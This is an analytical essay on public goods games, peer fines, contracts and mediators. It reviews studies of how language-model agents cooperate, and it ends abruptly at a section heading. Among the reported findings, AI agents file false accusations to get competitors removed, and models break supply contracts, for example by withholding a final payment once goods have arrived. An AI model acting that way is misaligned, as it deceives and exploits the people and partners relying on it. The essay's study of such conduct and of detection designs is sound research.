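Suppose seven players with 20 tokens each play the public goods game only once. Each plans to contribute everything and then spend one token fining anyone who does not. If everyone follows the plan, each player earns 52 tokens. A player who keeps its 20 tokens is fined by the other six and ends up with 49.4. No player gains by deviating, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

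If one player keeps its tokens anyway, a self-interested player would not spend a token to fine it, because there is no later round in which the fine could help recover that token. A free-rider who foresees this would not expect to be fined.

Game theorists exclude such threats by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every player does the best they can, given the others' plans, from every point the game could reach, including points it would reach only if somebody deviated. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as a credibility test. The plan with fines fails this test at the fining stage. If the number of rounds is known, the plan fails in the last round and then, by backward reasoning, in all the earlier ones. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) concludes that rational players never pay to punish.

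This forecast has a poor record. Partners in Zurich gave nearly all their tokens in the last round with fines. Theory is little more accurate without fines. It predicts zero contributions however much each token returns, but *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) notes that people give more when the return is high and start giving again when the game restarts. Many language models don't fit the forecast either. The typical model in Bin Tareaf's study bought fines in almost every run, and contributions often fell anyway, so a shortage of willing punishers did not cause the decline there.

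Fines can also be credible in theory if the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and the plan adds that everybody stops contributing for good if anyone fails to pay for a fine that is due. A player who refuses to pay saves 1 token now but loses 12 in every later round, because earnings fall from 32 to 20. Paying is worthwhile if 12δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which holds when δ is above about 8%. Without fines, the threat to stop contributing would have to outweigh the 15.4 tokens that a free-rider gains, which requires a δ of at least 56%. Fines therefore make cooperation possible in games that are likely to be much shorter, provided that everyone can see who paid for them.

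A reputation for punishing can have the same effect if future partners will hear of it, and so can social preferences. If a player would give up a token to make a free-rider lose three, the player's threat of a fine is credible even in the last round. DeepSeek-R1 behaved like such a player in Li and Shirado's test of third-party punishment.

Some theorists question the backward reasoning itself. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) considers players who follow a rule, such as "cooperate until somebody defects", with the same probability at every point in the game. Such players can't defect only in the last round, because becoming less likely to follow the rule there makes them less likely to follow it throughout the game. They therefore keep cooperating even when they know which round is last, provided that the later losses from defecting outweigh the immediate gain.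 The argument extends to public goods games, and it may apply to some language models, such as the largest in Teo's study, which hardly reacted when told that the round was the last.

Another solution is to put the players' own money at stake. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that deposits can support cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium in a public goods game with a known end. The game has to last long enough for the accumulated stakes to outweigh the temptation to defect in the final rounds, and somebody has to hold the deposits.

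### Four ways to change the rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four changes to the rules: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They tested each in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma, all of which tempt players not to cooperate. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the lower price wins a bonus at the other seller's expense, so each wants to undercut the other.

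Their public goods game has three players, each with one unit to contribute or keep. The pot grows by a factor of 1.5, so a contributed unit returns half a unit to each player. Here are one player's earnings, without a contract and with a simple one that pays each contributor 1 point, half from each of the other two:

| What the other two do | Contribute | Keep | Contribute, with contract | Keep, with contract |
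|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One contributes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Neither contributes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Without the contract, a player always earns half a point more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. The contract reverses this difference, so a player doesn't need to trust the others or predict what they will do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each player earns 1.5 points.

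Repetition instead gives players a reason to contribute because keeping a unit can reduce what they earn in later rounds. The same three players stay together and see what happened in the last three rounds, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another. A player that keeps its unit gains half a point once. If the others then stop contributing for good, it loses half a point in each later round, or 2 points over the four more rounds it can expect on average.

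Under the reputation mechanism, partners change every round, but each player can see how its current partners treated others in the past. A fuller version also shows how those others had behaved, so a player can distinguish a free-rider from someone who withheld a contribution to punish one.

A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know in advance. Suppose it contributes for everyone if all three players delegate, and otherwise keeps the units of those who did. If the other two have delegated, a player earns 1.5 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. Delegating carries no risk, because the mediator contributes only if all three delegate.

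The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and could vote for any number of proposals, and the program used the one with the most votes. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that purely self-interested players can cooperate under all these arrangements. Their Theorem 1 applies to a one-off game that has a Nash equilibrium, such as everyone keeping their unit, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as everyone contributing. With a mediator or a contract, the players can obtain the better payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true under repetition or the fuller version of reputation, if another round is likely enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because refusing every contract and keeping every unit remains an equilibrium.

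For the simpler form of reputation, and for histories that go back only a few rounds, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium. The experiments used such short histories for both repetition and reputation, so the proof shows only that they meet the same weaker standard that a threat of fines already meets in a one-off game.

### Where fines fit in

*CoopEval* leaves three well-known devices out of its comparison: non-binding talk, a public commitment by one player before the others move, and a third party who recommends moves to the players. In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues explain that they excluded these devices because defecting remains the best choice under each of them, whatever the others do. The appendix doesn't mention peer fines, and that reason would not quite apply to them, because a player who expects six fine tokens does better by contributing.

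In a one-off game, fines would still fail the theorem's test, since nobody has a reason to pay to impose them. In a game of unknown length they can pass it, as the calculation with δ shows. Therefore only contracts and mediators have a theoretical advantage over fines, because they work even if the players never meet again. Repetition and reputation, like fines, depend on future interactions.

A contract can also charge players who keep their units, like a fine. But the players agree to the charge before anyone acts, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether collecting it is worth the cost. The money also goes to the other players, whereas a fine removes it from the game.

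### How much the models cooperated

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with a little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

With no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning gave only its decision and still defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in the other games but kept its unit about 80% of the time in the public goods game. It had nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game when it answered directly. In this study, it wrote out its reasoning first, and the prompt gave its own points as the goal. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that even models without a reasoning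 mode may have learned from reasoning text that other models produced, but they didn't test this.

The table gives each mechanism's average payoff as a percentage of the possible gain, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The selection columns show the results after higher-earning models had displaced the others.

| Mechanism | All four games | After selection | Public goods game | After selection |
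|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Repetition | 58.7 | 99.2 | 33.2 | 99.4 |
| Reputation, simple | 32.1 | – | 17.2 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 22.7 | – | 10.2 | – |
| Mediator | 69.5 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 100.0 |
| Contract | 80.1 | 99.9 | 87.6 | 99.6 |

Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game, where the models' proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping in 94% of cases, whatever the other players did. Mediators did worse partly because some models proposed poor ones, and partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often declined to delegate. If a mediator contributes only when all three players delegate, one refusal stops everyone's contribution.

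The average payoff can be high even when some players do badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. The estimate for Claude is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.62, but a low score is plausible because contracts can move points between players as well as encourage contributions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

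Theory and behaviour diverged most under reputation. The fuller records make the stronger proof possible, but they led to less cooperation than the simple ones. In extra tests with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to rise when another round became less likely, although a shorter future should make defection more attractive. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A proof that self-interested players could cooperate under some rule evidently doesn't show that language models will, and the same caution applies to the proof that rational players never pay for fines.

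### Selection for high payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether cooperation would last by simulating a population that began with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more than the rest increased their share. Without a mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative models, and the average payoff fell from 7% of the possible gain to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose to 99% or more.

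A model can gain by exploiting others only while the population still includes models it can exploit. In one simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second most in the mixed population but finished second from last. Models that reliably cooperated did better as their share of the population grew.

Tewolde and colleagues take this as evidence that the mechanisms can withstand strong pressure for individual gain. But their simulation only covered a choice among six existing models. They did not train a model to find weaknesses in a contract or a mediator, which a developer who wanted higher earnings might do.

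### Reports to a central program

Agents can also report what they see to a central authority that imposes the penalties. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with groups in which half the agents were well behaved and half were not. Depending on the setting, the agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or shared a fishery adapted from GovSim. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims or a duty to fish sustainably. An agent could report any other agent, and the program acting as the authority could remove the accused, who then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

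Agents lose no points by reporting, so nobody has to sacrifice points for the group's benefit, but they also lose none by making a false accusation. In the simple version, where any report led to immediate removal, badly behaved agents used reports to get rid of competitors. Some of these agents had been retrained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure computer code, and nobody had taught them to misuse reports. In the two competitive settings, the simple version removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the retrained violators. In the fishery, however, retrained agents mostly filed accurate reports, because an agent that overfishes hurts everyone, including other violators.

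One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model read the accused agent's recent actions and judge whether that agent had broken a rule. They also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check, which deterred false reports but punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse.

Their sturdier design gives each agent a reliability score, which begins at 2/3. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, the score is

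(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The sum in the denominator makes each false report count for more than the one before. For an agent with no valid reports, the score falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. When an agent files a report, the program adds that agent's score to a running total for the accused, and it checks the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, as are two reports from agents with one false report each, or four from agents with two false reports each.

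Escalating penalties limit how many false reports an agent can hide among true ones. Without escalation, each false report counts the same as each valid one, so an agent that files 100 reports can include 33 false ones and still score 2/3, compared with only five under escalating penalties.

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best design removed half as large a share of well-behaved agents as the simple version did, while removing violators at the same rate. They also compared the designs on a score that equals 1 if removals are random and 2 if a design always removes twice as large a share of violators as of well-behaved agents. The first three columns of figures are for retrained agents, and the last three are for agents prompted to win at all costs.

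| Design | Social media, retrained | Chatbots, retrained | Fishery, retrained | Social media, prompted | Chatbots, prompted | Fishery, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 3.38 | 5.07 | 1.24 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 1.25 |
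| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |

Escalating penalties beat the simple version in all six columns and in six further tests with prompts that encouraged misuse of reports. They ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 tests, more consistently than any other design, although checking every report worked better against prompted agents in the two competitive settings.

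These scores measure how well each design identifies violators. They don't show whether the threat of removal led agents to break fewer rules or catch fewer fish, which is the effect researchers look for when they study fines. Removal is also much harsher than losing three tokens, so a wrong accusation does more damage than a fine imposed on the wrong agent.

### Who does the enforcing

Contracts, mediators and managed reporting all need somebody outside the game. A contract needs an enforcer who can transfer points after the players have acted. Players must trust a mediator to follow its announced plan, and a reporting system needs a judge of violations. With peer fines, the players monitor one another's contributions and decide whom to fine, although in the laboratory a program still collects the fines. Repetition needs no outsider either, yet it reached 99% after selection in *CoopEval*.

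In *CoopEval*, enforcement is easy because the program has access to every move and few moves are possible. Judging conduct is harder. Ye and Steinhardt used a larger model to decide after the game which agents had broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. The small model that checked reports during the game had less evidence, since it was given only the agents' actions and not their written reasoning.

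Whether an agreement is enforced also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to cross a board of coloured squares, and each agent needed chips that its partner held. The agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average when nothing enforced them. Contracts that a program carried out automatically raised the pair's joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

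Contracts in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at every turn, did worse than no contract when neither agent could finish alone. Both agents reached the goal in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. Wyse and colleagues found that the two types of contract covered about the same number of squares. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, and they usually cited the contract when they declined a trade.

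Newer models still broke agreements when no enforcer was present. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol 11-week supply contracts with partners that kept to the contract for as long as the models did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role, and making the terms easier to meet didn't help. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The supplier could no longer respond by withholding goods, just as players in a public goods game can't respond to free-riding in the last round by contributing less later.

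In those games, the models were told only to maximise their own returns. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, though the models usually earned less. The expectation of future dealings can therefore partly replace an enforcer, and it also makes a peer fine credible.

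## Whether reasoning, newer models or the instructions cause the free-riding

In early 2025, o1-mini agents kept at least 15 of their 20 tokens in about 69% of decisions, while Llama-3.3-70B agents with the same instructions never did. Training a model to reason may be what makes it free-ride. But newer models in general might also contribute less, whether or not they reason, perhaps because developers now train them on similar material. Or the behavior might depend mostly on the instructions, meaning the goal the prompt states, its wording and the size of the payoffs. These explanations predict different results:

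| Suspected cause | Switching reasoning on in one model | Newer model with reasoning off | Changing the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Contributions fall | Contributes as older conventional models did | Reasoning still lowers contributions under each goal |
| A shift in newer models | Little change | Contributes less than older models | Newer models still give less under each goal |
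| The instructions | Little change once the goal is fixed | Little change once the goal is fixed | Contributions change a lot |

The evidence is consistent with a mix of causes. Reasoning can sharply lower contributions when a model knows nothing about how the others play, and the goals stated in the instructions also have a large effect. A general shift toward free-riding in newer models has the least support.

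### Weak points of the 2025 comparison

All the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, while the conventional ones came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Among OpenAI's models alone, the figures are still higher for the two conventional models (13.7 and 14.9 tokens) than for the reasoning models (5.4 to 12.6), so the gap is not just a difference between companies. It could still come from something specific to OpenAI's reasoning training.

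Most of the free-riding also comes from seven games: five with o1-mini, one with o1-preview and one with o3-mini at its high setting. These games produced about 92% of all contributions of five tokens or fewer. Each game contains 105 contributions, but the seven agents see and respond to one another's play, so a single game is closer to one observation than to 105.

The medium setting of o3-mini contradicts the paper's general claim. Its agents always chose the sanctioning institution and paid for enforcement. Their average contribution of 11.1 tokens would have earned them about 46.6 tokens a round without fines. They earned 41.5, which implies that each agent spent roughly one token a round on fining others. These agents gave too little for the group to do well, but they did not free-ride or avoid enforcement.

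The prompts may also have encouraged competition. They state no goal, but the sample history in the paper ends each round with the agent's rank. Each token an agent contributes puts it one token further behind every other member of its group, whatever the multiplication factor, because they all get the same share of the pot. An agent that cares only about rank therefore has no more reason to contribute when the factor is higher, which could help explain why o1-mini didn't give more when it rose to 2.5. Llama agents had the same information and gave nearly everything, so the rank could only have mattered to a model already inclined to compete.

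o1-mini free-rode less when the game was presented as a story about a community project, but that version changed more than the setting. Its prompt also included a statement that players' success depends on how well the group collaborates, and an instruction to think about what is best for themselves and potentially for the community. Players also had to give their decision before their justification, rather than after it as in the original. Llama gave 18.8 tokens in this version and 18.7 in the original, so writing its reasons first seems to have made no difference to how much it gave.

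### Reasoning with and without a history

Step-by-step reasoning reduced cooperation in the tests by Li and Shirado and by Bin Tareaf, but in the 2025 comparison GPT-4o wrote out its reasons and still contributed. What the agents knew about earlier rounds may partly explain this difference. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games, including a public goods game, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In the prompt, they told the agents to aim for the highest long-term total and said there was a 99% chance of another round.

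In the public goods game with no visible history, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 2.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it gave only its decision. When it could see earlier rounds, it contributed about 100% of the time either way. Li and Shirado's GPT-4o made a single decision with no history, whereas the agents in the 2025 comparison could see up to five earlier rounds. An agent with no history may analyse the round in isolation, where keeping everything pays best, while an agent that sees others contributing has a reason to sustain their cooperation.

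A visible history did not help every model equally. The table shows how often each model contributed when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6% | 74.9% | 64.6% | 50.3% |
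| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8% | 82.6% | 71.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning-trained) | 4.2% | 43.5% | 28.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning-trained) | 0.0% | 75.4% | 50.4% | 4.0% |

With five rounds of history, as in the 2025 comparison, the two reasoning-trained models contributed least, and with 80 rounds they almost stopped contributing. All seven models wrote out their reasoning, so the difference suggests that reasoning training itself lowers contributions. However, both reasoning-trained models are also OpenAI's, so the difference could instead come from other features of OpenAI's models.

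Their free-riding doesn't look like good calculation either. When another round is 99% likely, a self-interested player should expect to lose far more when the others stop contributing than it gains by keeping its tokens once. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models whose cooperation collapsed may lack the depth of reasoning needed to look past a record of old defections, which is almost the opposite of the claim that reasoning makes models defect.

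Reasoning can also reduce cooperation in other games, even with a long history. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. The content of the history mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models.

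The style of reasoning may matter too. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on reasoning texts from the public goods game that focused on long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of history, its contribution rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9%, and its cooperation in the trust game rose from 34.8% to 100%. But 98% of the training texts ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

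Some newer models behave almost identically with reasoning on or off. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of decisions without thinking and 26.5% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3% and 39.8%. The versions without thinking also wrote visible reasons, which may have narrowed the gap. These averages cover ten games, mostly played over ten rounds with the full history visible. Li and Shirado, by contrast, found a steep drop in cooperation between two earlier Gemini models that decided only once.

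Reasoning can also make a model cooperate more reliably when cooperating gives it a higher payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better choice. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time, though each played only one run per condition. The older conventional models did not always cooperate. So conventional models may look generous partly because they are poor at working out the payoffs.

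Free-riding also occurs in models without reasoning training. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares two small conventional models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, in a game where a group has to contribute for some time before the shared project returns anything. Qwen agents drifted into free-riding and their groups stagnated, while Llama agents reached the profitable stage. The study attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning and Llama's looser, more intuitive altruism. But the two models come from different companies and differ in much of their training, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Agents cooperated more, and more steadily, when they promised exact amounts than when they exchanged vague slogans, and mixed groups escaped stagnation more often. Outside incentives could fail in the early stage, before the project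 returned anything, so rewards and fines may not fix every kind of free-riding.

### Newer models from different developers

If newer models were generally less cooperative, the trend should appear at more than one company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* shows opposite trends at OpenAI and Google:

| Developer | Cooperation in successive models |
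|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% |

GPT-5 Mini is a reasoning model, unlike the two before it, so the latest drop in cooperation among OpenAI's models could be due to reasoning just as easily as to the newer generation. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of decisions, but it played only against fixed strategies, while the small models also played each other. Any difference in cooperation between large and small models could therefore be partly due to their opponents. The same study reports that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning does.

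Its results for Llama-3.3-70B are surprising given the 2025 comparison. Llama cooperated only 14.3% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22.2% after a partner defected. A label such as "cooperative model" evidently doesn't carry over from one game and prompt to another.

Gemini 3 Flash varied just as much. It cooperated in more than half of its decisions in the study of 25 models but almost never in *CoopEval*'s one-off games, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points. The difference could come from that instruction, which the sample prompt in the study of 25 models lacks, or from the chance to play repeatedly with the same partner, and neither study separates these two explanations.

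Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, report that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when agents put individual gain first. They had six models write strategies and turn them into computer programs, then ran the programs in groups of 4 to 256 players for 20 rounds. Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each game. In the public goods game, each player contributes or keeps its single token, and the pot doubles.

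Groups of exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed nothing and earned the minimum. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, groups did better than all-exploitative groups only when most of their strategies were collective. These three models are the newest in the set and all are reasoning models, so the results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being newer.

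DeepSeek-R1 helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of being a newer model because it is an older reasoning model. Its groups did well even when every strategy was exploitative and earned the maximum when every strategy was collective, which made it the most robust of the six models. This is evidence that reasoning training alone is not enough to cause free-riding. But R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game, and its strategies changed more than any other model's when Willis and colleagues switched to wording adapted from the 2025 comparison. Its good result may therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

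The study can't show how often these models free-ride by default, because every version told them to be either collective or exploitative. Its simulation does show how exploitation could spread once some users ask for it. The 512 simulated users began evenly divided among the models and instructions and tended to copy whoever earned most. With public goods groups of 64, exploitative Claude strategies spread to at least three quarters of the population in all 100 runs, after 14 generations on average. By the end, the population captured only 12% of the possible gain from cooperation.

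Zheng and colleagues tested still newer models, including in games where agents chose an institution. In their game without fines where contributions declined, the agents did not free-ride from the start either. But those agents had personality profiles, so this is weak evidence about how the models play without them.

### Stated goals and the size of the numbers

Changing one word in the instructions can move the same model between extremes. In the commons game of Willis and colleagues, only Claude achieved the best possible result at every group size when all its strategies were collective, but its groups scored close to the worst possible result when most were exploitative. Mistral-7B, a small conventional model, wrote nearly the same strategies under both instructions. A more capable model may be better at carrying out whatever goal it has. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues,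 one sentence about the players' own cash also changed what Claude and Gemini paid.

Models also respond to changes that should not matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like switching from dollars to cents, this does not change each player's best choice. Five models each played copies of themselves, in 10,000 games altogether.

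| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Grok's range is nearly as wide as the gap between o1-mini and Llama in 2025, when o1-mini gave 27% of its endowment and Llama gave 94%. The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt, and was largest in English for four of the five models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward, and this inconsistency may explain differences between languages.

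Something similar may have happened in the 2025 comparison, where the researchers varied the endowment. With 10, 20 and 40 tokens to give, o1-mini contributed 5.0, 5.4 and 6.1 tokens on average, a rise of only about one token while the endowment quadrupled. This is weak evidence, because the larger endowment also made each fine relatively weaker, and the 10- and 40-token versions had only one game each.

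Instructions about character did not always work as intended. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale, and Qwen's gap was 68 points even at the larger ones. Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the models may have misread the game, in which payoffs are prison-style penalties to be minimised. If a player mistakes the penalties for rewards, cooperating appears to give a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a selfish player would cooperate. If so, some of the measured cooperation results from misreading the payoffs.

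Incompetence can also look like selfishness. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, only 0.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's private thoughts contained an explicit refusal to help, but its groups did badly because it handled the task poorly. Contribution rates alone don't show whether a model is free-riding deliberately or has misunderstood the rules.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The instructions alone cannot explain the 2025 gap, because Llama and o1-mini received the same ones. Most plausibly, the prompt did not specify a goal, and the models pursued different ones. Several of OpenAI's reasoning models apparently pursued points for themselves, and reasoning made them better at earning those points, at least within a single round. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

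A direct test would run one model with reasoning on and off, and with no goal, the goal of raising its own total, or the goal of raising the group's total. It would try each combination in a group without fines, a group with fines, and the Erfurt setting where agents choose between the two, for 18 versions in all. Twenty games of each, with seven agents and 15 rounds per game, would be 360 games. At the prices Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid, these would cost about $100 with a model as cheap as Llama and about $20,000 with one as expensive as o1-preview.

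If reasoning causes free-riding, contributions should be lower with reasoning on under all three versions of the instructions. If reasoning mainly makes agents follow their stated goal more closely, agents that reason should give less than those that don't when told to maximise their own total, and more when told to maximise the group's. The version with no goal would then show which aim the model adopts by default. Comparing imposed fines with a choice of institution would show whether reasoning makes agents avoid enforcement or respond differently when they are subject to it.

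The prompt should leave out the players' ranks, state that both institutions give the same second endowment, and ask for only a number when reasoning is off. A short quiz on the payoffs before the game would identify models that misread them. Researchers could also vary the moral stakes of the story, as Backmann and colleagues did for social dilemmas in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025).

Switching reasoning off does not undo the training behind it. A model that learned to maximise points while being trained to produce long chains of thought may still try to maximise them when it answers immediately. To isolate the effect of this training, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it. To test whether newer models generally free-ride more, they would need to compare older and newer models from several developers, all with reasoning off.

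## Why language models reward more and punish less than people

In the Erfurt game, people used 1.66 fine tokens for every reward token. None of the models in the 2025 version used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o used almost no fines. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that language models understand deterrence, the use of threats to prevent free-riding. But the models may have been conserving tokens, because a reward moves a token from one player to another while a fine destroys four.

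The ratios don't show which explanation is right. Some models with low ratios fined as much as people did but gave many more rewards. People also prefer rewards under slightly different rules.

### The tokens behind the ratios

A ratio doesn't show how many fines and rewards there were, but average earnings give a rough estimate. Without fines, players earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token they contribute, so any shortfall is the amount lost to fines. Dividing the shortfall by four gives the number of fine tokens, and the ratio then gives the number of reward tokens. Both numbers appear below, per round for each member of the sanctioning institution.

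| Players | Fines per reward | Fine tokens | Reward tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 1.66 (all rounds) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| People, last round | 1.66 (all rounds) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | under 0.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 1.1 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 3.2 | 6 |
| o1-preview | 0.08 | 1.1 | 13 |
| o3-mini, low | 0.22 | 1.1 | 5 |
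| o1-mini | 0.60 | 3.0 | 5 |
| o3-mini, medium | 0.71 | 1.3 | 2 |
| o3-mini, high | 0.88 | 3.8 | 4 |

By this estimate, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini at its high setting all fined more than people did in their first round. Their ratios are lower because they also gave more rewards. Llama seems to have spent nearly all of its second endowment on rewards, about enough to give three tokens to each of six other members. The estimate assumes that the ratios count tokens and that every reward reached another player. If Llama agents sometimes misaddressed their rewards, the estimate counts those lost rewards as fines.

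The human ratio is uncertain too. Gürerk reports a standard error of 0.60 across seven groups, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 3.1. The ratios for five of the nine model configurations fall inside it.

### What each sanction costs the group

A player who keeps all 20 tokens costs the group 12. Making that unprofitable takes six tokens of fines, which destroy 24 tokens in total, so the group comes out ahead only if the fine brings more than two extra rounds of full contribution. If the free-rider ignores the fine, or it falls on the wrong member, the 24 tokens are wasted. A misplaced reward costs the group nothing. An agent that aims to raise the group's total, and doesn't know how the others will react, therefore has good reason to prefer rewards.

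Rewards encourage contributions only if free-riders don't get them. At the estimated level of Llama's rewards, a free-rider would lose 18 tokens if the others stopped rewarding it, more than the 15.4 it gains by keeping its endowment. But if members reward everyone equally, each gets back what it spent, and free-riding is as profitable as before. One Llama agent proposed rewarding everyone equally when everyone had contributed everything. It also wrote that the best strategy would "potentially punish those who have not, if there were any", so it had at least thought of treating free-riders differently.

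Players can also free-ride on rewards by contributing everything and collecting rewards while giving few. The o1-preview agent that earned 66 tokens in one round had received 19 reward tokens. If everyone in its group contributed fully, it must have spent only five of its own tokens on rewarding others.

Making rewards wasteful would be an easy way to test whether agents prefer them because they destroy no tokens. If giving another agent one token cost two, agents with that motive should give fewer rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the price and strength of fines for Llama and o1-mini, but they don't report the ratios of fines to rewards in those runs.

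### When people prefer rewards

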